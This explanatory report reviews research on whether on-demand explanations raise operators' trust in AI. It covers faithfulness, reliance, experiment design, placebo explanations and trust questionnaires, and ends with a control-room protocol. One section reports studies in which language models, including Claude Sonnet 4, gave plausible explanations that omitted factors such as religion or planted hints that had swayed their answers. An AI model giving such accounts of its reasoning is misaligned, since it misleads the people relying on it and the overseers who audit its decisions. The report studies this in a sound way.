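# Measuring whether on-demand explanations increase operators' trust in AI

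## What on-demand explanations are and what trust in an AI system means

An on-demand explanation is an account of an AI system's output that appears only when the user asks for it, usually by pressing a button or opening a panel. An automatic explanation appears with every output. Developers build both kinds into systems that advise doctors, planners and plant operators, and they often expect the explanations to increase trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on users' trust, describes the evidence that they do as mixed or inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that "trust" can mean either what people say about a system or what they do with it, and more of either is desirable only if the system deserves it.

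In this report, an "operator" is anyone who decides whether to act on an AI system's output, including a physician reading a suggested diagnosis. As an example, a hypothetical company employs 400 operators in its control rooms. When an alarm goes off, an AI system labels it as a real fault or a false alarm, and the operator on duty accepts or rejects the label. The label is right 80% of the time. The company picks 200 operators at random and gives them a "Why?" button beside each label, while the other 200 see the same labels without the button.

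### What the button can show

Pressing the button could bring up several kinds of explanation. One is a list of weighted factors, which might show that rising vibration counted strongly towards "real fault" and a recent sensor replacement counted slightly against it. Software has to estimate these weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main ways to do this for language models, where the factors are the words of the input. A program can delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. It can also fit a much simpler model that approximates the complex one around the case in question, as LIME does, or calculate what each word adds across many combinations of the other words (Shapley values, an idea from game theory). However, a list with one weight per factor can't show how factors combine. For example, high vibration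 may mean trouble only in a pump that is running slowly.

The panel could instead show similar cases, such as three earlier alarms with nearly the same readings and what engineers found each time. The operator would then make the comparison. It could show a rule, such as "if pressure rises while the inlet valve is closed, label the alarm a real fault." Or it could show reasons that a language model wrote, either as a short justification of the answer or a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model produces before it answers.

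### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these explanations can give a believable account of the alarm while misdescribing how the AI reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose the AI labels alarms mostly by the sensor line they come from, because one line produced nearly all the false alarms in its training data, while the panel displays a paragraph about pressure trends. An experienced engineer might well agree with that paragraph, which would make it plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when, for example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can detect the problem just by reading the explanation, because checking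 it requires knowing how the system works, and a person who knew that well enough would not need the explanation.

Language models do produce explanations of this kind. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of hiring, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute. In one loan pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other. It explained both decisions mainly by the same debt-to-income ratio, which it treated as a decisive problem in the rejection and a tolerable one in the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so a loan officer reading either one could not have told that religion might have affected the decision. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more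 often, which is a small effect. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses gave religion as a reason.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured the same gap by planting hints in 498 multiple-choice questions, for example in a visual pattern or in the question's metadata, and looking at the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Across 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a "Why?" panel that shows only the reasons in the final answer would often omit the hint. The exact percentages are uncertain because, in related work on the same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the texts gave rates spanning 12.9 percentage points.

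An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they follow the system more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Sun treats this kind of help as a third property, utility. An experiment on operators can establish at most utility. If the 200 operators with the button do better, the company still does not know whether the panel shows how the AI labels alarms. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The punctuation example shows that this claim is too strong for average results, but it seems sound as a warning about future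 use, since the next software update may end the chance match between convincing explanations and right answers.

### From WHY and HOW to expandable panels

Explanation on request is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, asked questions about the patient and applied if-then rules to the answers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of that work, traces the feature to a debugging command called RULE, which printed the rule the program was working on. The team saw that physicians could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis, one of the developers, then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

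Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a MYCIN session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The reply gives the purpose of the question (to determine the organism's category), three facts already on record, and the rule that the answer would complete: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves the explanation one step up the chain of goals. HOW, followed by the number of a fact, shows where that fact came from, which in one case is the physician's answer to question 11. MYCIN's WHY explained the program's questions, so the "Why?" button in the control room is closer to HOW.

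MYCIN printed the rules it was applying, which made its explanations faithful in a way that is much harder to achieve with a neural network. But the rules did not contain the medical knowledge behind them, so a student could see which rule had fired without learning why it held. Trust was an early aim, and the developers wanted explanations partly for acceptance and persuasion. When they later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

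Interest in explanation then faded along with expert systems. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, call the two decades from the early 1990s an "explainability winter". It ended when deep neural networks left users, and often developers, unable to tell how a system had reached its output. They also warn about justifications that pass for explanations. For example, a message that the country's best physicians supplied the system's knowledge may persuade people to trust the system without teaching them where it fails.

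The button reappeared in robotics with *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, in which Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a prototype that logs events while the control program runs and answers the user's questions from the log. Office and clinical software has mostly used layered explanations. The design planned in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) opens with a short summary in plain language, which users can expand to see the passages that influenced the classification, and then a ranking of factors. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a further move from fixed panels to dialogue in which users ask follow-up questions. A layered panel shows some explanations automatically and others on demand, so anyone who reports its effect has to specify which layer they mean.

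The argument for hiding explanations until someone asks is that reading them takes effort. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) argues for showing them only when users need them, because they can cause stress and add to mental load. They can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed people looking more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. On-demand display avoids some of this effort and distraction, but an operator who does not suspect a mistake will probably not ask for the explanation.

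### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

Much of this research starts from the account of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The paper defines trust as an attitude, specifically a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow from trust. Operators form beliefs about the AI, and these beliefs influence their trust, which in turn shapes whether they intend to follow the label. They act on that intention if circumstances allow.

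Trust influences how much operators rely on an AI system but does not determine it, because circumstances often intervene. An operator with thirty alarms waiting may accept a label she doubts because checking it would take ten minutes. A veteran may think highly of the AI and still overrule it because he is surer of his own ear for a failing pump. Visser and colleagues cite an early finding that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the resulting state of risk. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. Evaluators can record trust as an attitude only through stated trust, meaning what operators say about their trust in the system, usually on a questionnaire.

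Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into performance (how well the automation does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An explanation mostly supplies process information, and on their account people tend to trust automation whose workings they understand and consider adequate to the task. On the same account, an explanation can also lower trust. An operator who presses a "Why?" button and finds that a label depends on a sensor she knows is broken should trust that label less. Visser and colleagues argue that much of the literature neglects this use of explanations to expose wrong outputs.

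Lee and See also distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches the system's capability, from resolution, which is how finely trust varies as that capability varies. If a system labels 80% of items correctly, an operator who gives every label 80% confidence is right on average but cannot tell a good label from a bad one. The company could teach her that average by posting the system's accuracy rate, but an explanation panel might give her a reason to trust one label more than another.

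Reliance means acting on the AI's output, whether or not the output is right. Whether it was appropriate depends on the truth about the alarm, as four cases from the control room show:

| Alarm | AI's label | What engineers found | Operator's decision | Kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump overheating | Real fault | Worn bearing | Accepts | Appropriate |
| Tank level falling | Real fault | Stuck float sensor, tank full | Rejects | Appropriate |
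| Gas detector | False alarm | Small leak | Accepts | Over-reliance |
| Pressure spike | False alarm | Electrical noise | Rejects | Under-reliance |

Appropriate reliance therefore includes overriding the AI when it is wrong, as the operator does with the tank. In older work on automation, "misuse" and "disuse" mean roughly the same as over-reliance and under-reliance, and Lee and See give real cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

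Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. The operator at the gas detector showed this bias if he ignored a second gauge that was already reading high. If every available reading pointed to a false alarm, he over-relied on the AI without being biased. Explanations could weaken the bias by drawing his attention to the second gauge, but they could also strengthen it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that people are often persuaded by a language model's explanation of its own answer even when the answer is wrong, and they expect the resulting trust to encourage automation bias.

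### Three questions to keep apart

An evaluator of the "Why?" button has to ask separately whether operators say they trust the AI more, whether they follow it more, and whether they follow it more when they should. Suppose operators accept 75 of every 100 labels without the button and 85 with it. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the button helped. If the extra ten labels are all correct, the button has reduced under-reliance, but if they are all wrong, it has made the plant more dangerous.

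Even the answer to the first question can depend on how researchers measure trust. In the nurse-scheduling study, participants welcomed the explanations, and four of them connected explanations with higher trust and more willingness to act on the advice. A team that had only held interviews would have reported a success, but the explanations did not significantly change participants' scores on the trust questionnaire, the number of suggestions they accepted, or their confidence in their decisions.

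All three questions are harder to answer because operators with the button choose which explanations they see. One operator might press it on every alarm in her first week and never again, while another presses it only when a label looks odd. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. If operators likewise open explanations mostly when they already doubt the label, they will accept few of those labels, and the explanations will seem to reduce trust in the AI even if they have no effect. Operators who press the button often may also be more cautious to begin with. An operator who has never pressed it may still give the AI a higher score on the questionnaire because the button is there.

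## Designing the comparison with and without explanations

Operators choose when to press the "Why?" button, so the company can learn little about whether explanations increase trust by comparing those who press it with those who don't. Sun found a small positive correlation (r = .26) between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and how often they used the AI's explanation to reach a decision. Reading explanations may have raised their trust, or people who already trusted the system may have read more explanations. Assigning the button at random avoids this problem, since the two groups of 200 should then start with about the same level of trust. The company still has to decide what each group sees, which alarms they work on and in what order, and any of these choices can change the result.

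### What each group sees

The simplest interface shows the AI's label alone. A second adds an automatic explanation to every label, and a third puts the explanation behind a button. Some researchers also use a placebo explanation, a text that has the form of a reason but carries no information. Each pairing answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| On-demand explanation and label alone | Does having the button change trust or decisions, whether or not operators press it? |
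| Automatic explanation and label alone | Does showing an explanation every time change them? |
| On-demand and automatic explanation | Does it matter that operators have to ask? |
| Placebo and label alone | Does the mere appearance of a reason change them? |
| Real explanation and placebo, displayed the same way | Does the content of the explanation matter? |

The difference in the top row is the availability effect, which is the one the company needs to decide whether to install the button.

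A study that compares only on-demand and automatic explanations cannot show whether either kind raises trust. Suppose operators who can request explanations with a button rate their trust at 3.6 out of 5, and operators who see explanations automatically rate theirs at 3.3. If operators who see only the label also average 3.6, the button has not changed trust, and the automatic panel has lowered it, perhaps by cluttering the screen. If they average 3.0, both kinds of explanation have raised trust. The difference between the button and the automatic panel is 0.3 in both cases, so the study needs a group without explanations to distinguish them.

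A group without any AI is also useful, because comparing it with a group that sees only predictions shows whether the predictions themselves help. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people working alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation. Predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Without the prediction-only group, the benefit of the predictions would have looked like a benefit of the explanations.

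To isolate the effect of the explanation, the comparison has to show both groups the AI's label at the same moment. Some interfaces hide the label as well as the explanation until the operator asks, which makes the comparison a test of on-demand advice. An operator who sees an unlabelled alarm has to form her own view first, and she may press the button only to get the label. If she never presses it, she has no AI output to follow or override, so her decision doesn't measure reliance. This design is closer to the cognitive forcing functions studied in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which are meant to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept advice.

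### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from an experiment at a library copying machine. A researcher asked people who were about to use the machine to let them go first, sometimes giving no reason, sometimes a real one (being in a rush) and sometimes an empty one (having to make copies). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real one and 93% when given the empty one.

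Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, ten per group, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. One group got no explanations. Another got placebo explanations, for example that the app needed her details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The third got real explanations of how the app used her age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs. On nearly every trust question, the median answer was higher in both explanation groups than in the group without explanations, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Four people in each explanation group chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, compared with nobody in the group without explanations.

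Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and reported only descriptive results. Their placebo also had some content, a claim that users would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. Some participants mentioned that promise when they explained their choice. The real explanations also showed how certain the system was, and the four people in that group who chose the salad gave this as their reason. So the study is better evidence for including a placebo group than for the claim that any explanation will do. The researchers themselves recommend using a placebo as a baseline, because otherwise an effect can't be credited to the content of an explanation.

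An uninformative explanation does not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, meaning plausible but unfaithful ones. Fewer of these users followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation. This may be because a bogus explanation makes claims that people can disagree with, unlike "because the algorithm calculated it".

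A placebo explanation is harder to use when operators have to request it. An operator who presses "Why?" and reads that the system labelled the alarm a real fault "because the readings matched a real fault" will probably press the button a few more times and then give up. After that, the placebo group effectively sees only the label. The comparison is therefore most informative early on, and researchers need to record how quickly each group stops asking.

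### Real decisions and proxy tasks

Many experiments ask people to predict an AI system's output from an explanation, rather than make decisions with the system. This proxy task shows whether the explanation conveys how the system works. It also forces people to read the explanation, whereas an on-demand design lets them choose whether to read it.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a proxy task and a real one favour the same explanations. A simulated AI judged whether a plate of food was more than a given percentage fat, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true answer and guessed what the AI would decide. They trusted the AI slightly more with pictures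 than with ingredient lists (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale).

In the second experiment, people judged the plates themselves. Among the 65 who saw the AI's advice together with explanations, the preference reversed, with trust averaging 3.68 for ingredient lists and 3.44 for pictures. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw pictures answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for those who saw ingredient lists. A team that chose an explanation by trust ratings on the real task would therefore have picked ingredient lists, even though people who saw them missed more of the AI's errors.

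The real task also included a group that saw recommendations without explanations. According to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, explanations raised trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. The group without explanations had only 19 people, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results. When another 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, most preferred the pictures, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made participants think harder about the explanations. Evaluators who want to know how operators use an explanation button should therefore leave them alone while they work and interview them afterwards.

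Proxy tasks can still show whether people understand an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves, with highlighting meant to mark the part that decided the class. The 51 people who saw entirely correct highlighting averaged only 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of them predicted well, while others stayed near chance, and only 14 could name the pattern the AI used. An explanation that fails such a test is unlikely to help anyone catch an error, but passing doesn't show that operators will open the explanation during a shift or use it well.

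### Planting errors at a known rate

To find out whether added trust is deserved, the company must know which labels are wrong. In daily operation, wrong labels may be rare and may take days to discover, so experimenters plant errors at a known rate.

Experimenters can invent the AI's errors or collect real ones. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI and wrote its mistakes themselves, such as mistaking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, trained a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies, then picked 30 biographies it had got wrong. Twelve volunteers labelled these without seeing the AI's answer. The team dropped 11 biographies on which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's mistake, because someone who agrees with the AI there may have made the same mistake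 unaided. Collecting real errors takes more work, but it keeps the explanations that a real system produces when it is wrong, which may be more convincing than any an experimenter would invent.

The error rate determines how much operators gain by agreeing more often. Suppose an explanation makes them accept five more labels in every hundred, regardless of whether the labels are right. If 80% of labels are right, operators make four more correct decisions and one more mistake, for a net gain of three. If only half are right, the gains and losses cancel out. In neither case have operators learned which labels to doubt, but in the first the explanation appears to have improved their judgement.

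In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw written explanations, and their decisions were 2.9 percentage points more accurate. The explanations raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The improvement therefore came from people agreeing more with an AI that was usually right. It could shrink or disappear with a less accurate system, so studies need to report results on right and wrong outputs separately.

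Experimenters can also control the stimuli so tightly that an explanation has little chance to help. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two further AI judgements, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. The AI's advice was right equally often whether these two judgements agreed or disagreed. This let the researchers attribute any change in behaviour to the display, but it also meant that participants could gain nothing by treating disagreement as a warning. Participants became more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In a real system, the AI might well be wrong more often when the two judgements disagree, and the same display could then be more useful.

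In the control room, operators are used to an error rate of 20%, so the experiment matches it. If the real system mislabeled only 2% of alarms, planting errors in 20% would probably make operators more suspicious than they are at work, while planting errors in 2% would give only one wrong label in every fifty. A company in that position might run a longer experiment, or accept the higher rate and draw only modest conclusions about trust.

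### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation for a wrong label can reveal the mistake, for instance by naming a sensor the operator knows is broken, or hide it by giving plausible reasons. A bad explanation for a right label may lead her to abandon a correct decision. The average effect of the button depends on how often each of these cases occurs, so an experiment should include them all and count them.

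Earlier results on wrong explanations are mixed. Baer and colleagues review studies in which explanations raised trust even when incorrect, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it. The effect probably depends on whether people can judge the task for themselves. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) gave 162 people an unreliable system for a task whose answers were hard to assess, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust higher than those who saw predictions alone. In a bird-identification study that Baer and colleagues describe, incorrect explanations made people's answers less accurate, and non-experts' accuracy fell the most.

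A planted flaw also has to be large enough to have an effect. Baer and colleagues moved their highlighting so that it overlapped the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People's predictions were correct 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% of the time, respectively. The evidence for a drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, and accuracy did not change meaningfully between 70% and 55%, because nearly everyone was already close to guessing. A company that plants slightly misleading explanations and finds no harm may have made the flaw too small.

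### Difficult decisions and the cost of checking

An explanation can help an operator reject a wrong label only if it makes the mistake easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, so anyone who followed the path could catch the error.

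In the first experiment (340 people), the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it in 50 by 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye. The researchers suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a wrong answer. The path saves almost no effort in a small maze, which is already easy to solve, but saves a lot in a large one.

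The other experiments changed the effort or the reward. When the explanation was a written list of moves ("left, left, up"), people over-relied on the AI more than with the highlighted path and no differently than with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the illegal crossing turned blue, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for a correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

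Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 170 people to read written moves and compared them with the 170 who had already seen highlighted paths in the first experiment. They used the same recruitment rules for both groups but did not randomly assign people to the two types of explanation, which weakens the comparison. A control room could easily repeat this mistake by giving the button to next spring's intake and comparing them with last autumn's. The problem would be worse if anything at the plant had changed in between.

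Zhang and colleagues' findings seem at first to contradict the maze results. They showed 200 people biographies and asked for each person's profession. All participants saw the AI's prediction, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against it. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies that each participant judged with its help. The researchers measured difficulty by how much participants disagreed with one another when working without the AI. Explanations reduced agreement with wrong predictions on easy biographies. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared for the hardest biographies, where the trend was towards more over-reliance.

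"Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes longer, but it has one clear answer, and a path through a wall is plainly wrong. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the person could be either a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't show which. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's recommendation, and that most explanations don't. Both results fit this argument, as does Cau and Spano's (2025) finding that explanations were most beneficial when they came with confident, correct predictions. That finding leaves open how much explanations help in the cases where an operator most needs them.

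An experiment on alarms should vary how hard the explanations are to check. An operator who reads "the tank is empty according to float sensor 3" can check this by glancing at the camera. If she reads "the vibration pattern resembles bearing wear", she may have to send someone to the pump. If the experiment includes only explanations of the first kind, the explanation button may look more useful than it will be when explanations are harder to check.

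The experiment's rules can also affect whether participants open an explanation. Mishra and colleagues made participants stay on each car for at least 20 seconds, which keeps people from rushing when the explanation is already on the screen. If participants had to press a button to see the explanation, the same rule would mean that reading it took almost no extra time, because they would have to wait anyway. Zhang and colleagues paid participants a penny per correct answer on top of their fee, which gives them less reason to press a button than an operator who will be held responsible for a burst pipe.

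### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's label

In a one-step workflow, the operator sees the alarm and the AI's label together and decides once. In a two-step workflow, she first decides alone, then sees the label and may change her mind. The two-step workflow shows more directly whether the AI influenced her, because an operator who accepts a wrong label in a one-step workflow might have made the same mistake without it.

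*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* used two steps and counted how often people switched from their first answer to the AI's. Participants with no AI experience who saw text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. They switched almost as often (73.3%) when they had been right and the AI was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. Participants with AI experience were better at telling them apart, switching 51.1% of the time in the first case and 36.9% in the second. A one-step experiment could not have produced these figures because it doesn't record a first answer.

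However, asking for a first answer changes what people do next. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. If the extra step already makes operators more careful, the explanation may produce less improvement. If operators don't record a first judgement in their normal work, they would also be using an interface in the experiment that they won't use on the job.

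Zhang and colleagues kept the one-step workflow and still learned what people would have decided alone. Before the AI appeared, each participant classified nine biographies drawn at random from the 14 on which the AI was wrong. They saw the remaining five later, with the AI's prediction. Every biography therefore had answers from some people who had seen the prediction and some who hadn't. Comparing these answers shows how far the AI moved people on average, though not whether a particular person changed her mind. This design seems the better choice for a control room where the label arrives with the alarm.

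### Order, practice and feedback

The company could use fewer operators by having each one work for a while with the explanation button and for a while without it. This within-subjects design compares each operator with herself, so differences between people don't affect the comparison. In a between-subjects design, each operator works under only one condition. This requires more people, but nobody brings habits from one condition into the other.

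Carry-over is a serious problem when testing explanations, because an operator who has read thirty of them has learned something about how the AI labels alarms and keeps that knowledge when the explanation button is removed. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the operators start with the button and half start without it. This works only if the carry-over is the same in both directions. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.4 points, and operators who lose the button keep 0.2 points of that increase. Operators who start with the button will show a difference of 0.2 between the two conditions, those who start without it will show the full 0.4, and the average will be 0.3, a quarter less than the true effect.

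Mishra and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Buçinca and colleagues all used separate groups to compare conditions with and without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues used a counterbalanced within-subjects design only to compare pictures with ingredient lists. Within-subjects comparisons suit features that have little lasting effect on operators, such as whether an alarm is easy or hard to check. Separate groups are safer for testing the explanation button.

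Participants also need practice before the comparison begins. In pilot runs, Vasconcelos and colleagues saw unstable behaviour until people had got used to the AI, so they added a training phase. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants given fully correct explanations rose above chance, as a group, by the seventh training trial. An experiment with ten alarms and no practice mostly measures how people learn to use the interface.

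Another choice is where to put the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues put them at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, so that all participants had the same history with the AI when they rated their trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues placed them at random. Fixed positions make participants easier to compare, but the result then comes from a single sequence, and a mistake on the second alarm may affect how operators respond to every later one. With hundreds of operators, random order is better because both groups will have about the same mix of early and late mistakes.

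Operators who get feedback after each decision learn how accurate the AI is, whatever the explanations say. Both groups then learn roughly the same accuracy rate, so the difference in trust between them may shrink. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback only in training because they didn't want people's opinion of the AI to shift during the test, and Zhang and colleagues gave none. Operators in a real control room often learn what the engineers found, but usually later. Giving feedback during practice but not during the test comes reasonably close to the conditions of a single shift, but it can't show whether a difference in trust lasts once operators have spent months learning whether they or the AI were right.

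### Novices and trained operators

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public online. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, who might have done too well on their own for the AI to help. Novices are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and they are suitable participants if the question is whether people in general find an explanation convincing.

They are a poor substitute for operators in a test of whether people catch errors, because catching an error usually takes knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. For example, "The label depends on sensor 14" is useful to a technician who replaced that sensor last week but means nothing to a newcomer. The bird study suggests that experts are also harder to mislead. But trained operators have years of habits and may hardly look at a panel they don't think they need, so the button could have less effect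 on them, good or bad. The company should test its 400 trained operators and record who is new to the job.

### A protocol for the control room

The following protocol runs in a training simulator, because nobody should plant wrong labels on live alarms.

1. Engineers choose 80 past alarms from another site whose causes they know. The AI labelled 64 of them correctly and 16 wrongly, in line with its usual 80%. The engineers keep the explanations that the system produced at the time, and note whether an operator could check each label from her desk within a minute.
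2. The company sorts its 400 operators by experience and gives the button to a random half of each band. All operators see the label as soon as the alarm goes off.
3. In the first session, each operator judges 20 of the 80 alarms without any AI. The sets differ from operator to operator, so every alarm collects about 100 unaided judgements.
4. The second session starts with ten practice alarms from outside the set. Two have wrong labels, and the simulator reveals the true cause after each decision.
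5. Each operator then works through her remaining 60 alarms in random order, with the label on screen and at the pace of a normal shift. She gets no feedback, and nobody asks her to think aloud. The simulator logs her decisions and any presses of the button.
6. She fills in the trust questionnaire immediately afterwards, before anyone tells her how many labels were wrong.
7. The company compares all 200 operators who had the button with all 200 who did not, including those who never pressed it, and reports right and wrong labels separately.

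The 60 alarms in the main test break down as follows. Operators without the button get the same mix but never see the explanations.

| Label and explanation | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, sound explanation | 21 | 21 |
| Right label, misleading explanation | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong label, explanation reveals the mistake | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong label, explanation hides the mistake | 3 | 3 |

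The engineers choose these proportions so that every kind of alarm appears often enough to study. The real system's mistakes may be hidden more or less than half the time, so the company should weight the results by the frequencies in its own records before predicting the button's effect at the plant. If the button raises trust, a second experiment in which it shows placebo explanations can test whether the content of the real ones caused the increase.

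## Measuring stated trust

After the 60 alarms, the company has to score the operators' opinion of the AI. Most researchers use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. A higher score may mean more trust, but it may also mean that operators like the screen better or have got used to the system.

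### From answers to a score

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, that operators rate on a five- or seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The score is usually the average rating. Before averaging, researchers reverse the rating of any item that expresses a lack of trust. On a five-point scale they subtract the rating from six, so a 2 for "I am wary of the system" counts as a 4.

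Suppose the company uses the eight-item scale that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommend in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. One operator might answer like this:

| Item (paraphrased) | Answer | Score | What else could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have confidence in it, and it works well | 4 | 4 | General satisfaction |
| Its outputs are predictable | 3 | 3 | Practice with the system |
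| I can count on it to be right every time | 2 | 2 | Knowing its error rate |
| I feel safe relying on it for right answers | 3 | 3 | How dangerous the alarms are |
| It works quickly | 5 | 5 | The speed of the software |
| I am wary of it | 2 | 4 | Misreading a negative item |
| It does the job better than a novice would | 4 | 4 | Opinion of novices |
| I like using it for decisions | 3 | 3 | The look of the screen |

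Her scores total 28 and average 3.50. Averaging makes the result less dependent on how she reads any one item. However, an operator who knows that the AI is wrong a fifth of the time ought to disagree with the third item. If the "Why?" button taught her where the AI fails, her score on that item might drop because she understood the system better.

Researchers use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check that the items belong together. It approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A high alpha shows that a scale is consistent, but not that it measures trust, since eight ways of asking whether operators like the screen would also produce a high alpha. Researchers need other evidence of validity, such as people giving a good system higher scores than a bad one.

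### The main questionnaires

The most widely used scale is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Seven of its twelve items express trust (the system is dependable, I am confident in it) and five express distrust (it is deceptive, its actions will cause harm). Hoffman and colleagues object to some of the items. They find it unclear what integrity would mean for a machine, and see no need to ask people how familiar they are with a system when the researcher already knows how long they have used it.

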